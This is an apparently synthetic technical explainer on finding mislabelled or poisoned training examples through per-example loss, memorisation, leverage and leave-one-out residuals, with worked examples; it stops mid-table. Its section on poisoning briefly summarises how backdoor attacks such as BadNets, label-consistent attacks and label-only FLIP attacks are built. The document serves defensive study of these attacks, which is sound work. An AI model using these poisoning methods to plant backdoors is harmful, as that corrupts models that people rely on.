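# Detecting corrupted training examples through per-example loss in overparameterised networks

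## Per-example loss, corrupted data and memorisation

Machine-learning training sets usually contain some corrupted examples. An annotator may have clicked on the wrong class, a web crawler may have picked up the wrong caption, or someone may have planted the example on purpose. Loss-based detection methods look for these examples by measuring how badly a model fits each one. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", a model that has learned the general pattern from thousands of other cats and dogs will give that label a low probability, so the example will have an unusually high loss. But modern neural networks are typically overparameterised, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit every training target, including wrong ones. Such a network can memorise the "dog" label, after which the example's loss may no longer be unusually high.

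The per-example loss is the training loss of one example under a given model, before averaging over the data. For a classifier, the usual choice is cross-entropy. The model assigns each class a probability, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the example's label. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) write this as −log(p_y) in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.90, the loss is 0.105 (with natural logarithms). If it gives the label 0.01, the loss is 4.61. The formula uses the example's label even if it is wrong, so a cat labelled "dog" has a tiny loss under any model that is confident it is a dog.

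In regression, the target is a number. The residual is the observed target minus the model's prediction, and the least-squares loss is its square. Suppose a weather record lists 31 degrees for a day when the model predicts 24. The residual is 7 and the loss is 49.

Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameters. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. So each example has a separate loss at every checkpoint. Training lowers the average loss, and since neither cross-entropy nor a squared residual can be negative, very few examples can have a large loss when the average is close to zero.

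### What can be wrong with an example

Label noise means wrong labels that arise without an adversary, and the noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong. Researchers often add the noise themselves so that they know which labels are wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard recipes with a transition matrix, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i ends up with label j. Symmetric noise at rate ε over K classes keeps the true label with probability 1 − ε and changes it to each wrong class with probability ε/(K − 1). Asymmetric noise favours particular wrong classes, for example by relabelling some trucks as automobiles but none as frogs.

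The loss of a wrong label depends on whether the noise is symmetric or the wrong labels agree with one another. With ten classes and a noise rate of 30%, consider a model that has learned how often each label goes with each kind of picture but has not yet learned any single example. For a picture of a truck, it would give "truck" a probability of 0.7, so a correct label would have a loss of 0.36. Under symmetric noise, each wrong label would have a probability of 0.033 and a loss of 3.40. If all the wrong labels were "automobile", that label would have a probability of 0.3 and a loss of only 1.20, because the model would have learned the consistent mislabelling as a pattern.

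Human errors look more like the asymmetric case. Wei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with three workers to an image. A single worker's labels were wrong 17 to 18% of the time. Majority voting reduced this to 9.03%, while picking a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one raised it to 40.21%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles far more often than other classes, at roughly 25 to 30%. The chance of an error also depends on the individual image, so wrong labels are concentrated on images that are hard anyway. Such images might well have a high loss even under their correct labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates an average error rate of at least 3.3% in the test sets of ten popular datasets, none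 of them corrupted for research. The rate is probably higher in training sets, which people tend to check less carefully.

A poisoned example is one that somebody inserted or altered on purpose to change what the model learns. Some poisoning aims to make the model worse at everything. NIST (2025) classifies this as an availability attack and notes that simple label flipping may require altering a large share of the data. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed limits when they had a special sticker on them. In the standard method, the attacker picks a few ordinary inputs, adds the trigger and changes their labels to the target class. The new label contradicts the visible content, which should raise the loss,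 but the trigger predicts the label perfectly, so a model that has learned the trigger can fit these examples very well.

Other attackers leave the labels correct, since attackers often control the data but not the labelling. In NIST's example of malware classification, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures decide its label. If a model can recognise a bird from its feathers, it can fit the correct label without learning the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) therefore perturbs the images just enough to make them hard to classify without the trigger. Because the labels are correct, a loss score could show only that an image is difficult, which is also true of many clean images.

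Conversely, a backdoor can be planted by changing only the labels and leaving the images intact. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) does this with a method called FLIP, which first trains models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data and records the path their parameters take. It then searches for labels on the clean images that would make a new model follow the same path, and keeps the most effective flips. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8%. In terms of loss, these examples are ordinary label errors, though not very random ones. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reports that, of 1,500 such flips in an attack meant to get trucks classified as deer, 1,297 were on images of trucks and 1,209 carried the label "deer".

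### Ranking, and where to cut

Detection has two steps, whatever the corruption, and they are evaluated with different measures. The first is to rank the training examples from most to least suspicious by a score, which here is the loss, highest first. The second is to choose how far down the list to delete, relabel or inspect.

The AUC measures how well the score orders the examples. It is the probability that the score ranks a random corrupted example as more suspicious than a random sound one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that sound examples tend to rank as more suspicious than corrupted ones. Precision and recall measure how well a given cut separates the two groups. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are corrupted, and recall is the share of corrupted examples that are flagged.

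A high AUC is compatible with dreadful precision, because the AUC compares one corrupted example with one sound example and so takes no account of how many there are of each. Suppose a cut catches 90% of the corrupted examples and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. (If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.965.) In a training set of 10,000:

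| Corrupted examples | Corrupted and flagged | Sound but flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (40%) | 3,600 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 990 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The score separates corrupted from clean examples equally well in every row. In the bottom row, though, eleven out of twelve flagged examples are clean, because the score flags a tenth of the 9,900 clean examples (990) and nine tenths of the 100 corrupted ones (90). Much of the research on noisy labels uses noise rates of 20 to 60%, where this problem is much smaller, but poisoning rates are near the bottom of the table.

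Dey and Islam trained a network on 50,000 images, 1,500 of them with flipped labels, and scored every image by that network's loss. On the truck-to-deer attack the AUC was 0.893, but removing enough high-loss images to catch 90% of the flips would also delete 14,382 correctly labelled images, nearly 30% of all those correctly labelled, at a precision of about 0.09. On a dog-to-cat attack the AUC was 0.757, and catching 90% of the flips would delete 29,393 correctly labelled images. Whether that many false positives is tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged examples. A person who checks them by hand can stop after the top few hundred, in which case the order at the very top of the list matters much more than the AUC.

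### Memorisation and the random-label experiment

All of this takes for granted that wrong labels have a higher loss than right ones, and so that the model has not simply learned them by heart. A fitted label is a training label that the model now predicts, whether the label is right or wrong. Memorisation is a narrower notion: fitting an example's label only because that example was in the training set. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the amount of memorisation of example i as

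mem(i) = Pr[model trained on all the data predicts y_i] − Pr[model trained without example i predicts y_i],

where the probability runs over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters. A typical photograph of a dog gets the label "dog" with or without its own help, so its score is near 0 even though its label is fitted. If the cat with the label "dog" comes out as a dog in every run that includes it and in 5% of the runs that leave it out, its score is 0.95. Feldman and Zhang point out that a training algorithm has no other way to fit a label that the rest of the data does not predict. This applies to some correct labels as well, namely those of examples unlike anything else in the set.

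How much can a network memorise? Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, settled the matter for the image classifiers of the time with a very plain experiment. They took CIFAR-10, replaced every label with one drawn at random, kept the random labels fixed from epoch to epoch, and trained standard networks on the result without changing the training settings. There was nothing to learn in these labels. The networks fitted them anyway:

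| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

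Even the worst of these networks failed to fit only about 330 of the 50,000 labels. Test accuracy on random labels is necessarily at chance for ten classes. Fitting random labels is nearly pure memorisation by Feldman and Zhang's definition. A model trained without an example matches its random label only one time in ten, so a label that is always fitted when the example is in the training set has a memorisation score of 0.9. Training took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, which is closer to ordinary label noise, the networks still fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption tested.

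On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Two standard measures against overfitting, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), only reduced this to 91.18%. The one exception was on CIFAR-10, where AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

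Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. They project the inputs onto a line so that each lands on a different point, and give each point its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that point. The first input then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so the output weights solve a triangular system of equations, which always has a solution. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it (28 by 28 pixels, three colours), the formula gives 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient training will find such weights; the evidence for that comes from the experiment.

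As *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes, a random label is sometimes correct by chance, here about a tenth of the time. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) objects that the early results came from training without data augmentation, the routine practice of cropping, flipping and recolouring images so that the network rarely sees exactly the same input twice. The figures also describe only the end of training. According to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), networks learn simple shared patterns before they memorise.

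Per-example loss stops distinguishing corrupted examples once a network has trained long enough to memorise them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer image networks, both pretrained on ImageNet, on noisy data that included CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labels collected by Wei and colleagues. After 40 epochs, the networks predicted 99 to 100% of the wrong labels.

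When a least-squares model fits the training data exactly, all the residuals are zero, so every comparison is a tie and the AUC is 0.5 by definition. Cross-entropy losses can approach zero but not reach it, because the usual kind of classifier never gives any label a probability of exactly 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the losses, so a wrong label with a loss of 0.002 still ranks above a right one with a loss of 0.0005. But a perfect fit does not guarantee that the losses will stay in that order.

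## Residuals and leave-one-out errors in regression, up to an exact fit

In least squares, we can calculate exactly how much of the error in an example's target appears in its residual. Statisticians worked out most of the algebra for models with far fewer parameters than data points, where one bad record could spoil a regression. The same formulas show how this share shrinks as a model gains parameters. One of them, slightly rearranged, still gives a usable score when every training residual is zero.

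### Leverage

Write the inputs of the n examples as the rows of a matrix X with p columns, one for each parameter, and the targets as a vector y. If the columns are linearly independent, the least-squares coefficients are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and multiplying by X gives the fitted values:

ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it turns y into the fitted values ŷ. Its entry h_ij is the weight of target j in the fitted value of example i. The diagonal entry h_i, the weight of target i in its own fitted value, is the leverage of example i. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction* that the leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to p, so their average is p/n. Leverages depend only on the inputs. An example far from the others has high leverage because there are few nearby examples to constrain the fit.

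Suppose target i is wrong by δ. The error moves its fitted value by h_iδ, so its residual changes by only (1 − h_i)δ. The error also changes the residual of every other example j by −h_ijδ. Examples with correct targets can therefore have large residuals solely because another target is wrong.

Five points lie on the line y = x, at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Corrupting the last target from 4 to 9 changes the least-squares line to y = 2x − 1, with residuals of 1, 0, −1, −2 and 2. The corrupted point has a squared loss of 4, but so does the uncorrupted point at x = 3. The leverages (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6) explain the tie. The last point has a leverage of 0.6, so the 5-unit error in its target raises its fitted value by 3 and leaves a residual of 2. Its target also has a weight of 0.4 in the fitted value at x = 3, so the same error raises that value by 2.

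### Leaving one example out

The obvious remedy is to fit the line without the suspect point and measure its error in predicting that point, called the leave-one-out residual. Computing this residual for every point takes only one fit rather than n, by an argument that Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, credits to Golub and colleagues.

Let y_i* be the prediction for example i from the model fitted to all the other examples. Put example i back into the data, but with y_i* as its target. The fit does not change: the model already had the smallest possible loss on the other examples, and it has zero loss on the new one. So the hat matrix, applied to these modified targets, must return y_i* for example i. With the real targets it returns ŷ_i. The two sets of targets differ only in entry i, which has weight h_i, so

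ŷ_i − y_i* = h_i(y_i − y_i*).

Adding the ordinary residual r_i = y_i − ŷ_i to both sides gives y_i − y_i* = r_i + h_i(y_i − y_i*), and therefore

y_i − y_i* = r_i / (1 − h_i).

The corrupted point has a leave-one-out error of 2/0.4 = 5, which is exactly the error in its target, because the other four points lie on the true line. The sound point at x = 3 has a leave-one-out error of −2/0.7 = −2.86, so the two points no longer tie in magnitude, as their residuals did.

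The studentised residual makes a milder correction. If the ordinary noise in the targets has the same variance σ² everywhere, the residual of example i has variance σ²(1 − h_i), so residuals at high-leverage points are smaller for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of their targets. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all of them on one scale:

t_i = r_i / (s√(1 − h_i)), where s² = Σr_j² / (n − p).

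A variant also leaves example i out of the estimate s, so that a large error on that example does not inflate s and lower its own score. In the example, the corrupted point's score becomes infinite because the remaining four points are fitted exactly, so s is zero.

Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, measures how far all the fitted values move when example i leaves the data:

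D_i = r_i²h_i / (p s²(1 − h_i)²).

This is the squared leave-one-out residual times the leverage, up to a constant. Here are all the scores for the five points:

| x | y | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual | Studentised residual | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.50 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.25 | −0.61 | 0.05 |
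| 3 | 3 | −2 | 0.3 | −2.86 | −1.31 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 9 (true value 4) | 2 | 0.6 | 5.00 | 1.73 | 2.25 |

Cook's distance is a measure of influence, and an example can be wrong without being influential. If the same error of 5 sat on the middle point, its Cook's distance would be 0.375, well below the common rule-of-thumb cut-off of 1. (Self-influence scores for neural networks descend from the same idea.)

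The leave-one-out residual is not always the best of these scores for finding wrong targets. If the error of 5 is moved to the point at x = 3, the targets become 0, 1, 2, 8 and 4. The ordinary residuals are then 0, −0.5, −1, 3.5 and −2, and the corrupted point has the largest in absolute value. The leave-one-out residuals are 0, −0.71, −1.25, 5 and −5, so the uncorrupted endpoint at x = 4 ties with the corrupted point. This happens because a line fitted without the endpoint has to extrapolate to it, and the error at x = 3 distorts the extrapolation.

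The studentised residual ranks the corrupted point first in both cases, for a general reason. Suppose the data fit the model perfectly except for an error of δ in one target i. The matrix I − H is a projection, so it has no negative eigenvalues, and therefore h_ij² ≤ (1 − h_i)(1 − h_j). A sound example j has a residual of size |h_ijδ|. Dividing by √(1 − h_j) gives at most |δ|√(1 − h_i), which is the size of the corrupted example's studentised residual. A sound example can therefore tie with the corrupted one but cannot exceed it. This guarantee covers only a single error in otherwise perfect data, which is a very favourable case.

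### Masking and swamping

With several errors, the scores can fail in two ways. Swamping means that corrupted points make good ones look bad. This already happened in the example above, where the point at x = 3 lies exactly on the true line but has a leave-one-out residual of −2.86, because the line fitted without it still passes near the corrupted point. Masking means that corrupted points make one another look normal, and it is the more serious problem for a score that removes one example at a time.

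To see it, add a second copy of the corrupted point, so that the data contain (4, 9) twice. The fitted line becomes 2.25x − 1.25, and the scores are:

| Point | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.25 | 0.575 | 2.94 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | −1.25 | 0.175 | −1.52 |
| (3, 3) | −2.50 | 0.200 | −3.13 |
| (4, 9), corrupted | 1.25 | 0.375 | 2.00 |
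| (4, 9), corrupted | 1.25 | 0.375 | 2.00 |

Two of the four sound points now rank as more suspicious than the corrupted ones, giving an AUC of 0.5. Removing one corrupted point helps little because a similar corrupted point stays in the data and keeps pulling the line up.

Removing both at once does work. Shen and colleagues give the formula for leaving out any set S of examples, from which the residuals of the whole set follow:

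e_S = (I − H_SS)⁻¹ r_S,

where H_SS is the block of the hat matrix that belongs to S. For the twins, every entry of this block is 0.375, and the formula returns 5 for each of them, the full size of the error. The difficulty is knowing which set to try. A training set of 50,000 examples has about 1.25 billion pairs, and the errors may well come in larger groups. Robust methods such as least trimmed squares avoid the enumeration by fitting only the examples with the smallest residuals.

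### As the fit becomes exact

Since the average leverage is p/n, adding parameters pushes the leverages towards 1, and each example's residual keeps less and less of its own error. The original five points, with the single corrupted target at x = 4, show what this does to the ranking when polynomials of higher degree take the place of the line:

| Model | Parameters | Leverage of the corrupted point | Its residual | Largest residual of a sound point | Its leave-one-out residual | Largest leave-one-out residual of a sound point |
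|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 0.600 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5 | 2.86 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.886 | 0.57 | 1.29 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.986 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 5 | 5 |
| Quartic | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

The last four columns show absolute values. With the line, the corrupted point ties with a sound point for the largest ordinary residual. With the quadratic, a sound point has the largest, and with the cubic the corrupted point has a smaller residual than three of the four sound ones. Ordinary residuals therefore become misleading before they vanish at the exact fit. The leave-one-out residual of the corrupted point stays at 5, since any of the first three models recovers the true line from the other four points. But the leave-one-out residuals of the sound points grow, and with the cubic the one at x = 0 also reaches 5.

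The cubic is one parameter short of an exact fit. In any such model, the residual vector can vary in only one direction. If v is the unit vector in that direction and y is the vector of targets, the residual of example i is (v·y)v_i, its leverage is 1 − v_i², and its leave-one-out residual is therefore (v·y)/v_i. Because v·y is the same for every example, the targets, right or wrong, don't affect the order of the scores. For the cubic, the endpoints have the largest leave-one-out residuals wherever the error is. The studentised residuals are all equal in size, so their AUC is exactly 0.5.

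This is an extreme case of a more general instability. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022) prove that the average squared leave-one-out residual at this threshold grows without bound as the dataset gets larger, assuming the eigenvectors of the data point in random directions. In their experiment with 5,000 images of handwritten digits, both the leave-one-out error and the test error rose sharply when the number of random features in the model reached about 5,000, then fell as more were added. Near the threshold, 1 − h_i is tiny for many examples, and dividing by it magnifies any noise.

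A linear model is overparameterised when the rows of X are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. The hat matrix is then the identity, so every leverage is 1 and every residual is 0. The leave-one-out formula becomes 0/0, and no correction factor can recover the leave-one-out errors from the ordinary residuals.

### The leave-one-out residual of an interpolating model

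The leave-one-out residual is still well defined if there is a rule for choosing a model. When p exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, but they give different predictions at points outside the data. The standard choice is the vector with the smallest norm. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, converges to this vector, which makes the choice less arbitrary. Hastie explains that every gradient is a linear combination of the rows of X, so the coefficients stay in the span of those rows.

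The minimum-norm solution is also the limit of ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖β‖² to the squared loss, as λ goes to zero. Ridge regression with a positive λ never fits the data exactly, so the leave-one-out formula applies to it. The earlier argument still holds because putting example i back with its predicted target doesn't change the penalty. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use this to avoid the 0/0 that the formula gives at an exact fit.

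Let K = XXᵀ be the n × n matrix of inner products between examples. The ridge fit is ŷ = K(K + λI)⁻¹y. Subtracting this from y leaves

r = λ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

The matrix K(K + λI)⁻¹ plays the part of the hat matrix, so in the same way

1 − h_i = λ[(K + λI)⁻¹]_ii.

Both go to zero with λ, but they do so at the same rate, and the λ cancels in their ratio. What remains at λ = 0 is

y_i − y_i* = [K⁻¹y]_i / [K⁻¹]_ii.

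This formula needs only the targets and an invertible K, not the training residuals. Hastie and colleagues add that K can come from any positive definite kernel, without using X. A kernel is a function k(x, x') that gives the similarity of two inputs, and K_ij = k(x_i, x_j). The fitted function is then a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, f(x) = Σα_i k(x, x_i), with weights α = K⁻¹y.

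Suppose five examples have labels +1, +1, +1, +1 and −1, and the last label has been flipped. Each example has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to every other. The inverse of this similarity matrix has 5/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, so the weights α are 1 for the four correctly labelled examples and −3 for the flipped one. The model reproduces all five labels exactly, so every training residual is 0. Dividing each weight by 5/3 gives the leave-one-out residuals, which are 0.6 for the correctly labelled examples and −1.8 for the flipped one. Fitting the model to only the four correctly labelled examples confirms the last value, since it predicts 0.8 for the fifth and −1 − 0.8 = −1.8.

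If the model has an unpenalised intercept, K has to be double-centred (by subtracting the row and column means), and its pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. The scores in the example then become 0.5 and −2.

The reciprocal of the denominator, 1/[K⁻¹]_ii (0.6 here), is the squared length of the part of example i that no combination of the other examples can reproduce. Shen and colleagues describe the step from the full model to the leave-one-out model as a projection that removes this part from the coefficient vector. The leave-one-out residual is therefore the example's weight times this squared length.

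In practice, training usually stops slightly before the training loss reaches zero. With λ = 0.01 in the same example, the training residuals are 0.0098 for the sound examples and −0.0294 for the flipped one, so the flipped example still has the highest squared loss, nine times that of each sound example. A corrupted example need not have the highest loss in general, because close to an exact fit the training residuals are proportional to the weights α, and ranking examples by these weights gives the leave-one-out ranking only when the denominators in the leave-one-out formula are similar. In this example the denominators are identical by symmetry.

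Choosing a cut-off is harder than ranking because it requires an estimate of the noise. The usual estimate, s², is useless at an exact fit. Shen and colleagues build a substitute from the leave-one-out residuals. Their estimate is unbiased when p is below n but tends to be too high when p is above n, where a threshold based on it would tend to miss corrupted examples.

### Near-duplicates under an exact fit

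Masking still occurs when the model fits the training labels exactly. Suppose the previous five examples are joined by a sixth, also with a flipped label of −1 and with a similarity of 0.5 to the four sound examples. If its similarity to the other flipped example is also 0.5, the leave-one-out residuals are 0.83 for the sound examples and −1.5 for the flipped ones, so the score still ranks the flipped examples as more suspect. If the two flipped examples instead have a similarity of 0.95, as two nearly identical photographs with the same wrong label might, their residuals shrink to −0.15, while those of the sound examples are 0.61. The ranking is then completely reversed, with an AUC of 0. The reversal happens at a similarity of about 0.77.

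The weights α still distinguish the flipped examples, at −1.57 against 1.03 for the sound ones, so a model stopped just short of an exact fit would have its highest training losses on the flipped pair. The denominator of the leave-one-out residual hides the pair, because hardly any part of either photograph is unique. The leave-one-out residual can therefore do worse than the plain training loss, even in a nearly interpolating model. Leaving out both examples at once would give −1.8 for each, but that again requires knowing which ones belong together. This matters in practice because near-duplicates are common in scraped data and a poisoner can produce them at will.

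### How large an error has to be

The leave-one-out model for example i is fitted without that example, so an error of δ in its target shifts its leave-one-out residual by exactly δ, however many parameters the model has. Whether the shift is detectable depends on the spread of the leave-one-out residuals of uncorrupted examples, which is essentially the model's error on new data.

Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, gives a way to make this quantitative when the number of examples n and the number of input dimensions d are both large and of similar size. Cui studies linear models with a convex loss, a ridge penalty and Gaussian inputs, and defines the influence of an example as n times the squared distance between the parameters fitted with it and without it. In a large dataset with few dimensions, an example's influence depends only on that example.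 When d is comparable to n, it depends on all the other examples as well, which makes individual influences hard to predict, but their distribution over the training set still settles down to a definite shape. For the squared loss with noisy targets, this shape is a scaled chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and the scale is proportional to the mean squared error on new data. (For noisy targets, the result relies on a conjecture.)

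A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom is the square of a normal one. In this setting, influence is also proportional to the squared leave-one-out residual. So the leave-one-out residuals of sound examples are roughly normal with mean zero and a standard deviation τ equal to the root mean squared error on new data. If a few targets are wrong by δ, their residuals have the same spread around δ. Ranking by absolute size then gives

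AUC = Φ(δ/(τ√2))² + Φ(−δ/(τ√2))²,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an error as large as τ the AUC is 0.64, for twice τ it is 0.86, and for three times τ it is 0.97. The training loss does not appear anywhere in this formula. A model can fit every wrong target perfectly and still give a good leave-one-out ranking, as long as it predicts new examples well. And if it predicts badly, the corrupted examples disappear into the general scatter.

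For classification, Cui studies logistic regression with twice as many examples as dimensions. The examples closest to the decision boundary are the most influential on average. At a given distance from the boundary, examples that the model misclassifies have much more influence than those it classifies correctly. This is encouraging, since a flipped label usually puts an example on the wrong side of the boundary. But Cui's experiments contain no corrupted labels, and clean examples near the boundary are influential too, so a list of the most influential examples would mix clean and corrupted ones.

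### Very wide networks

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but a sufficiently wide one can behave almost as if it were. Hastie and colleagues sketch the reason. With a huge number of parameters, training may need to move each of them only very slightly from its random starting value in order to fit the data. Over such a small distance, a first-order approximation is accurate:

f(z; θ₀ + β) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + ∇f(z; θ₀)·β.

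Here z is an input, θ₀ the starting parameters and β the change that training makes to them. The gradient ∇f(z; θ₀) is a fixed list of numbers for each input, one per parameter. If the starting output is close to zero, training the network is then just linear regression on these numbers, with p much larger than n, and gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest β. The matching kernel is the inner product of two gradients,

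k(z, z') = ∇f(z; θ₀)·∇f(z'; θ₀),

known as the neural tangent kernel. Bachmann and colleagues cite proofs that, as the layers become infinitely wide, it converges to a fixed kernel that depends on the architecture and not on the random starting values, and that it barely changes during training. A recursion over the layers computes it, with no network to train at all.

So the formula [K⁻¹y]_i / [K⁻¹]_ii also applies to such networks. For a problem with ten classes, Bachmann and colleagues use ten targets per example, 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, which gives ten leave-one-out residuals. The denominator is the same for all ten because it depends only on the inputs. The formula saves a great deal of computation by avoiding a separate training run for each omitted example. To illustrate what such runs would involve, they give the example of training ResNet-152, an image network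 with about 60 million parameters, from scratch for every image left out of ImageNet.

On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with the kernel of an infinitely wide five-layer network, the average leave-one-out error from the formula followed the test error closely from about 500 examples upwards, and very closely at 20,000. When a growing share of the 20,000 training labels were replaced with random ones, the two errors still matched almost perfectly at every noise level.

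That result is about averages, and their main experiments do not rank individual examples by how likely they are to be mislabelled. They also compare each leave-one-out prediction with the true label, because they want to measure how well the model generalises and a random label would be meaningless for that test. Someone looking for wrong labels doesn't know the true label, so they have to compare the prediction with the given one. The formula gives this error just as easily, but its accuracy on average is little evidence of how well the error separates wrong labels from right ones.

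In another experiment, they took networks pretrained on ImageNet, froze everything but the last layer, and fitted that layer to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images by least squares. This makes the model linear, so the leave-one-out formula holds without any assumption about width. The best of the four networks, DenseNet161, had a leave-one-out accuracy of 71.3%, which is an excellent estimate of its test accuracy of 72.5%. But flagging every image whose leave-one-out prediction differs from its label would be a poor way to detect corrupted examples, because it would flag about 2,870 of the 10,000 images before anyone had added a wrong label. Ranking images by the size of their residuals might work better, but it relies on the same mediocre predictions.

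The computation is practical only for medium-sized datasets. The kernel matrix for 50,000 examples has 2.5 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For ImageNet it would take about 13 terabytes, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of examples. Computing the entries from explicit features takes on the order of pn² operations, as Hastie notes, which is a large number when p is the number of parameters in a network.

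The more fundamental limit is that most useful networks do not stay near their starting weights. They learn features, so their gradients change during training and the fixed kernel no longer describes them. Bachmann and colleagues' experiments with frozen networks show how much learned features matter for prediction. When random features replaced the pretrained ones, leave-one-out accuracy fell from 71.3% to 49.9% for DenseNet161 and from 67.5% to 37.1% for the smaller ResNet18. By the argument about τ above, worse predictions on new examples mean worse detection.

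Using the trained network's features instead brings back an old problem if the network learned them from the suspect data. Leaving an example out of the last layer does not remove its effect on the layers below, which may already have been fitted to its wrong label. The pretrained networks avoided this problem because their features came from ImageNet, not from the CIFAR-10 labels. In general, a valid leave-one-out score requires retraining the network without the example, or at least without a group that includes it, as in cross-validation. Even then, Cui warns, citing earlier experiments, the effect of removing one example is much more brittle in a neural network than in these convex models.

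## Why wrong labels have a higher loss early in training

Gradient descent tends to learn patterns shared by many examples before it fits isolated exceptions, even in a network that will eventually fit every label. A wrong label is usually an exception, so for part of the training run it has a higher loss than the correct labels around it.

### Shared patterns and isolated exceptions

The order is easiest to see in a kernel model (or a linear one) that trains on squared loss in very small steps. A step that reduces the error on example j also moves the prediction for every input that resembles j. The prediction f_i for example i therefore changes at the rate

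df_i/dt = Σ_j K_ij r_j,

where r_j is the residual of example j, K_ij is the similarity of the two inputs, and t is the learning rate times the number of steps.

The five examples used earlier have a similarity of 0.5 to one another. Four are correctly labelled +1, and the fifth has been flipped from +1 to −1. All predictions start at zero, so the residuals are 1 for the correctly labelled examples and −1 for the flipped one. The flipped example's own residual contributes −1 to the rate at which its prediction changes, but the other four contribute 0.5 each, for a total of +1. Its prediction therefore starts moving towards the correct label, and its loss, measured against the wrong label, rises. The predictions for the correctly labelled examples move in the same direction twice as fast.

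Since the labels stay fixed, the residuals satisfy dr/dt = −Kr. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of residuals across the examples that shrinks without changing shape, and the part of the residuals along an eigenvector with eigenvalue v decays as exp(−vt). Here the pattern of five equal residuals has an eigenvalue of 3, and every pattern that sums to zero has an eigenvalue of 0.5. The labels split into one part of each kind:

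(1, 1, 1, 1, −1) = (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) + (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −1.6).

Five correct labels would have consisted entirely of the fast kind. The flip is what puts anything into the slow part, and most of that part sits on the flipped example. At time t the residual is 0.6e^(−3t) + 0.4e^(−0.5t) for a sound example and 0.6e^(−3t) − 1.6e^(−0.5t) for the flipped one. In absolute size:

| t | Residual, sound | Residual, flipped | Gap | Ratio | Prediction for the flipped example |
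|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 3.5 | −0.06 |
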